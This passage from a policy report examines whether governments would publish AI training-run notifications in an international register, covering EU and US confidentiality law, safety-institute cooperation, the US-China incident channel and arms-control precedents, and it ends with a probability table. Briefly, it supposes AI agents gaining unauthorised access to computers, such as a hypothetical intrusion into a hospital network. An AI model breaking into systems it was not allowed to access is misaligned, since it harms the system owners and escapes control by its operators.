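No such agreement is close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Any forecast of what states would publish therefore has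 to assume that governments have changed their minds about an agreement, and they might also change their minds about secrecy.

### Sharing with foreign regulators under Article 78(5)

Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with relevant international and trade agreements, and the two sides must have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

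The paragraph does not define "adequate" or require the Commission to consult or even inform the developer. A developer could argue for a right to object by citing *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission must hear a company before giving a complainant documents that may contain its business secrets. But the court might not extend the rule to foreign regulators, because a regulator with a duty of secrecy poses less of a threat to the developer than a complainant does.

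No arrangement of this kind appears to exist for AI. The closest is a 2024 administrative arrangement between the EU and Singapore. MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* describes it as a framework for cooperation between the AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The European Commission's summary lists information exchanges, joint testing and standards among the subjects covered, but does not mention companies' confidential filings. The EU and the UK plan to launch a digital partnership in 2027 that could cover AI safety, though ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reports that they have not confirmed the details.

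Even with an arrangement in place, the AI Office might have trouble sharing a notification with the organisations it works with most. Article 78(5) covers "regulatory authorities", and the UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) shows that the AI Office supervises compliance and investigates possible infringements, while the UK institute does neither. CAISI, the American centre that tests models, has no regulatory powers either. The Commission could read "regulatory authorities" broadly, or send the information to a government department that does regulate.

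The EU has arranged similar exchanges in other fields. A 2013 agreement lets the Commission and Switzerland's competition authority exchange confidential evidence without the company's consent when both are investigating the same or related conduct. Such an arrangement for AI would be easiest for the EU to conclude with a close partner such as the UK or Japan, and hardest with China, because one reason for keeping notifications secret is the risk that foreign intelligence services will use them to plan thefts.

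Article 78(5) also refers only to authorities of other countries, so it would not clearly allow the Commission to send notifications to a new international agency that kept a register. The agreement creating the agency would have to authorise this, and it could, because treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and prevail over ordinary EU legislation.

### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule makes no exception for foreign governments. If BIS had collected training notifications under section 705, it could have given them to another country only under the President's power to release information for national defense. Using that power might be easier to justify for a confidential exchange with a rival than for publication at home. If China would reveal its training runs only in return for a list of American ones, an official could argue that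 withholding the American list would deprive the United States of valuable intelligence.

The Trade Secrets Act is more flexible, since it permits disclosures that another law authorises. In 2012, for example, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration to share certain trade secrets from drug inspections with trusted foreign regulators, provided the regulators could protect the information. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI.

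A treaty approved by the Senate could override section 705, either directly or through a law that Congress passed to implement it, but a statement of what two leaders agreed at a summit could not. This would matter for a register because the easiest agreement for a president to make would also change the secrecy rules the least.

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) may pass an incident report to the federal government, which could then warn China.

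Sharing a document with another government can make publication less likely. Under a 2009 executive order on classified information, US officials presume that disclosing information a foreign government supplied in confidence would damage national security. In the EU, Regulation 1049/2001 requires institutions to refuse access to a document if release would undermine international relations, however strong the public interest in disclosure. If the Japanese government sent the AI Office details of a Japanese training run, a journalist would probably find them harder to obtain than the notification of a European run.

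### What AI safety institutes exchange

Governments already cooperate on AI testing, mostly by sharing methods and findings. When the American and British AI safety institutes signed a memorandum in 2024, they planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Using a public model avoided the question of whether one government could show the other a company's secrets.

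Later agreements describe their subjects in similar terms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced in May 2026 that the two countries' institutes would share information on the capabilities of advanced models. In November the UK and Norway said they would exchange knowledge of capabilities and risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Neither announcement mentions training notifications, which none of the three countries requires.

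The UK's renewed partnership with Canada comes closer to providing for secret information. The two governments intend to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a copy of the official announcement. The Five Eyes are the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. Information sent through these channels is very unlikely to appear in a public register.

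The institutes do publish some joint work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the results of its third joint test, in which the European Commission took part. The test examined whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or posed cybersecurity risks. The results help the public judge how well the institutes can measure a risk, but they do not reveal what any developer plans to train.

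Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a similar division between the AI Office and the UK institute. The two would share evaluation tools, risk estimates and incident reports, but separately handle highly sensitive incidents, such as cyberattacks on AI companies, and any work that depends on proprietary data. If two friendly governments with similar aims should keep companies' secrets from each other, rivals would presumably share even less.

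Events in 2026 showed that even allies can lose access to models. The UK institute gets models from developers under voluntary agreements. According to The Decoder, in May it was the only public body outside the United States known to have tested Anthropic's Mythos directly, while the Commission was still discussing access. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US officials judged them secure. The UK announced in October that it had regained access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

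Asked whether this access would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). An agreement with binding duties to share would make the UK's access more secure than it is now. But the episode suggests that the US government thinks it should control even a close ally's access to an unreleased model.

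### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to establish what the White House called "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version refers to "AI incidents" but is otherwise almost identical. The two countries also set up a separate dialogue about risks and benefits.

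The announcement of the US-China channel for AI incidents gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would provide, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel so that each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month described no specific safety mechanism, EconoTimes reported.

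Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would each need a domestic system that made their main AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to pass on. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He also expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

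A warning need not reveal much about a model. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, US officials could tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, which systems it had affected and how to stop it, without disclosing how much compute the company had used to train the model. The channel therefore shows that two rivals may be willing to tell each other about accidents in confidence, but it is weak evidence that they would share information about training runs. Neither government has promised to publish anything that passes through it.

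### The argument from domestic practice

The case for expecting a nearly empty public register has two premises and a conclusion:

1. States will not publish under an international agreement what they withhold at home.
2. At home, they withhold training compute, plans, security measures and detailed test results.
3. A public international register would therefore show little beyond names and totals.

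The first premise is partly a statement about existing law and partly a prediction that states would not use an agreement to change that law. Anyone in the United States could read an international register online, so a government that put a filing on it would also be publishing the filing at home. Domestic disclosure bans would therefore apply unless the agreement or a new law changed them.

The second premise holds better for sensitive security details, which all three regimes protect, than for training compute or notice of future runs, which California does not collect. It also depends on timing, because the case for withholding a model's training compute weakens after the model launches.

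Both premises, if true, show what a register would leave out, but not that it would include names and totals. The EU must publish a list of models with systemic risk but has shown no sign of doing so, and BIS released no totals from its AI survey. The argument therefore suggests that a register would contain at most names and totals.

### Officials could release more than they have so far

One objection to this argument is that much of the secrecy comes from habit rather than law. Officials in all three regimes have some discretion to release information, so they could put a good deal in a register without new laws.

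The law gives officials some freedom to publish, but they have rarely used it. For example, the Commission was reluctant to name the companies it questioned in August 2026. An official who releases too much may face a lawsuit from the company and, in the United States, a criminal charge, while one who releases too little usually faces only criticism. An agreement that merely permitted publication would leave these incentives in place.

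The objection does weaken the forecast for released models. No outsider appears to have tested in court whether the Commission may refuse to disclose a released model's compute. If the General Court annulled such a refusal, the Commission might begin releasing these figures routinely and would then have little reason to oppose including them in a register.

### An agreement would give states a reason to reassure one another

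Parties to an agreement, unlike domestic regulators, need to convince rivals that they are keeping their promises, so they may be willing to disclose things they would otherwise keep secret. They might also want to reassure countries outside the agreement, whose citizens would bear some of the risk.

Nuclear arms control offers some support for this. Under START I, a 1991 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) exchanged data on their long-range missiles, and the public could see how many each country had at each base. Neither government would normally have published such figures during the Cold War.

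The United States and Russia disclosed less to the public under New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty, than under the treaty it replaced. They still exchanged detailed data, which let them reassure each other, but the public received Russia's figures only as national totals. For example, the State Department reported that on 1 September 2022 Russia had 1,549 warheads that counted towards the treaty limit and the United States had 1,420.

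Civil nuclear power is a closer comparison because, as with AI, much of the sensitive information belongs to companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its standard agreement, in use since the early 1970s, requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and generally forbids it to publish what it learns. The agency may publish summaries of the nuclear material under inspection only if its board decides to and the states concerned agree.

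Countries that have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 arrangement on ballistic missiles, notify one another before launching missiles and space rockets. Austria distributes the notices to these countries, and the public cannot read them. A register of training runs could work in much the same way.

*High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025), a study of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, discusses "qualified transparency", which gives oversight bodies access to information that companies keep from the public. An international inspectorate could apply the same idea to training runs. This would reassure governments that trusted the inspectors, but citizens who did not trust them would have little information to judge by.

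The need for reassurance therefore makes governments much more likely to share information with each other and somewhat more likely to publish totals. It has much less effect on whether they publish details of individual runs. The main exception would be a party that suspected the inspectors of bias or incompetence, which might insist on publishing those details so that employees, rivals and researchers could look for unreported runs.

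### The domestic evidence comes from three unlike regimes

The three regimes are a small sample, they serve different purposes, and none was written with an international agreement in mind. The US reporting rule never took effect, so nobody knows how BIS would have handled several years of filings.

If laws with different purposes all keep the same kind of information confidential, the reason is more likely to be the nature of that information than one legislature's preferences. This argument is persuasive for information about the security of model weights, but less so for training compute and plans, for which there are only two examples, one of them a proposal.

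The sample also omits China, which any serious agreement would have to include. China requires companies to file certain generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. Its internet regulator publishes the name of the model, the company and the filing date, and had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. It does not publish training compute or the security assessments that companies submit. This fits the pattern of publishing names and withholding details, but the filings concern public services, so they are weak evidence of how China would treat notice of a training run.

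These weaknesses justify less confidence in the conclusion, but they do not justify expecting a detailed public register. That would require a precedent, and no government seems to have collected training notifications and published them in full.

### States could make developers publish instead

A government can keep every filing secret and still inform the public by requiring companies to publish their own documents, as California and the EU already do. No secrecy rule discussed here stops a developer from revealing facts about its own model, although a government might restrict details that affect national security.

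The most damaging objection to the argument is that the public could still learn some of what states withhold. An agreement could require each party to make its developers publish a model's training compute at release. The government's copy of the notification would remain confidential, but the most useful number in it would be public.

The G7's Hiroshima process shows how an international body can publish company reports. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Developers answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers online under each company's name.

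The OECD published the first 20 reports in April 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, alongside several large Japanese companies and some much smaller organisations. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not in this first group. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD cannot fine companies that stay out.

The reports are evidence that companies will describe their safety practices in an international publication when they control the wording, but they are much weaker evidence about a register. The framework's questions are mainly about how an organisation works, not when it began a training run or how many operations the run took. The OECD also holds no confidential version from which it must decide what to release. Companies write their answers for publication and can leave out whatever they would rather not reveal.

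A compulsory version could go further, but governments would still have to agree on what to require. Judging by their domestic laws, they would probably begin with risk assessments and safeguards after release. Even California, which requires more publication than the other two regimes, does not make developers state their training compute and keeps reports on internal use confidential. The objection therefore holds for released models but largely fails for plans and current runs, which companies and governments both have reasons to keep secret.

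### What proposals for AI agreements say about confidentiality

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify limits on training, and most would keep the details from the public. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a government would report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international technical body before they began, and would include the training code and an estimate of the compute. The body's staff could inspect the training data under supervision, with logs of their access and safeguards against copying or unauthorised disclosure. The draft does not appear to provide for a public register of these runs.

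Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to limit what even inspectors learn. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model weights held in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information to prove how it had produced them. Inspectors could check the proof on computers that both sides trusted, without taking away the developer's code or data. If this worked, a state could show that a run was below the limit without revealing much else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) also explores ways to oversee large-scale training confidentially, including monitoring devices attached to chips and protected channels for whistleblowers.

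Another approach leaves the filings with national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's rules and enforcement met an agreed standard, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national oversight of airlines. The organisation could publish which countries had passed, while each regulator kept its companies' information confidential.

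*AI Model Registries* (McKernon and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers, but the entries it describes could also be used in an international one. Developers would report a model's architecture, size, training compute and data to their government, with safeguards for intellectual property and other sensitive information. The proposal relies heavily on comparisons with registers in other industries.

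These proposals draw their confidentiality terms mainly from arms control, other regulated industries and what the technology might allow. None appears to draw on how governments have handled actual training notifications, which is understandable for the earlier proposals because European filings began only in August 2025. The proposals are therefore not independent evidence of what officials would accept. They show that people who want strong agreements expect them to include confidentiality, perhaps because they doubt that states would sign otherwise.

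### A forecast for each kind of information

The table estimates the chance that the public could read each kind of information, either on an international register or in documents the agreement required developers to publish. The estimates assume that the United States, China and the EU have joined, that the register covers training runs above about 10^25 FLOP, and that the agreement has been in force for two years. The percentages are judgements and were not calculated with a model.

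| Information | Chance of publication | Domestic evidence | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of registered runs in each country | Likely (75%) | California must report incident totals; BIS publishes totals from other surveys but released none on AI | Lower if a total would identify one company |
| Names of released models and their developers | Likely (75%) | EU law requires a list; California's developers publish reports under their own names | Higher if the Commission publishes its list; lower if it still has not by 2028 |
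| Summaries of safety tests on released models | Likely (70%) | California requires them; the EU's voluntary code provides for some | Lower if US courts strike down compulsory publication |
| Totals of serious incidents | Likely (65%) | California requires an annual report from 2027 | Lower if OES publishes only vague ranges |
| Approximate compute of released models | Uncertain (50%) | An entry on the EU list would usually imply more than 10^25 FLOP | Higher if the agreement sorted runs into broad bands |
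| Exact compute of released models | Unlikely (25%) | The EU holds the figure in confidence; California does not collect it | Higher after a successful access request or a new duty on developers |
| Cluster locations | Unlikely (15%) | The US executive order asked for them, with no plan to publish | Higher if states agreed to list inspected sites |
| Planned and current runs, by developer | Very unlikely (5%) | The EU and the US proposal both protect them before launch | Higher if parties stopped trusting the inspectors |
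| Full test results and security measures | Very unlikely (under 5%) | All three regimes allow or require officials or developers to withhold sensitive details | Little short of a general change in attitudes to secrecy |

The estimated chance that states would publish national totals depends heavily on how many developers each country has. A total of one run for France would lead most readers to think of Mistral, while a total of nine American runs might reveal little about any one company. To avoid identifying a developer, the parties could combine countries' totals or publish a range. With a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, the register would contain many more runs, and the chance of publication would be closer to 90%.

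Whether states would publish names is less certain than the 75% estimate might suggest, because the best evidence for it is mixed. The EU's legislators required a public list, but the Commission has apparently not produced one. If the delay reflects only the later deadline for older models, it should end soon after August 2027. If the Commission is reluctant to name companies that have already announced their models, other governments would probably be even more reluctant.

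Publishing training compute in broad bands is a plausible compromise. A register could state that a released model took between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP to train, which would confirm that it was below a ceiling of 10^27. Rivals would learn less about the developer's costs than from an exact figure, because the top of the band is ten times the bottom. Independent researchers can often estimate a released model's compute about this closely already, so developers would struggle to show that the band did them much harm.

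The low estimate for plans applies only to publication. Governments would be much more likely to tell one another about large runs in advance, with a probability of perhaps 80% under the same assumptions, because a limit on training is hard to enforce if inspectors learn of a run only after it ends. With advance notice, a foreign government could know about an American training run months before the American public did.
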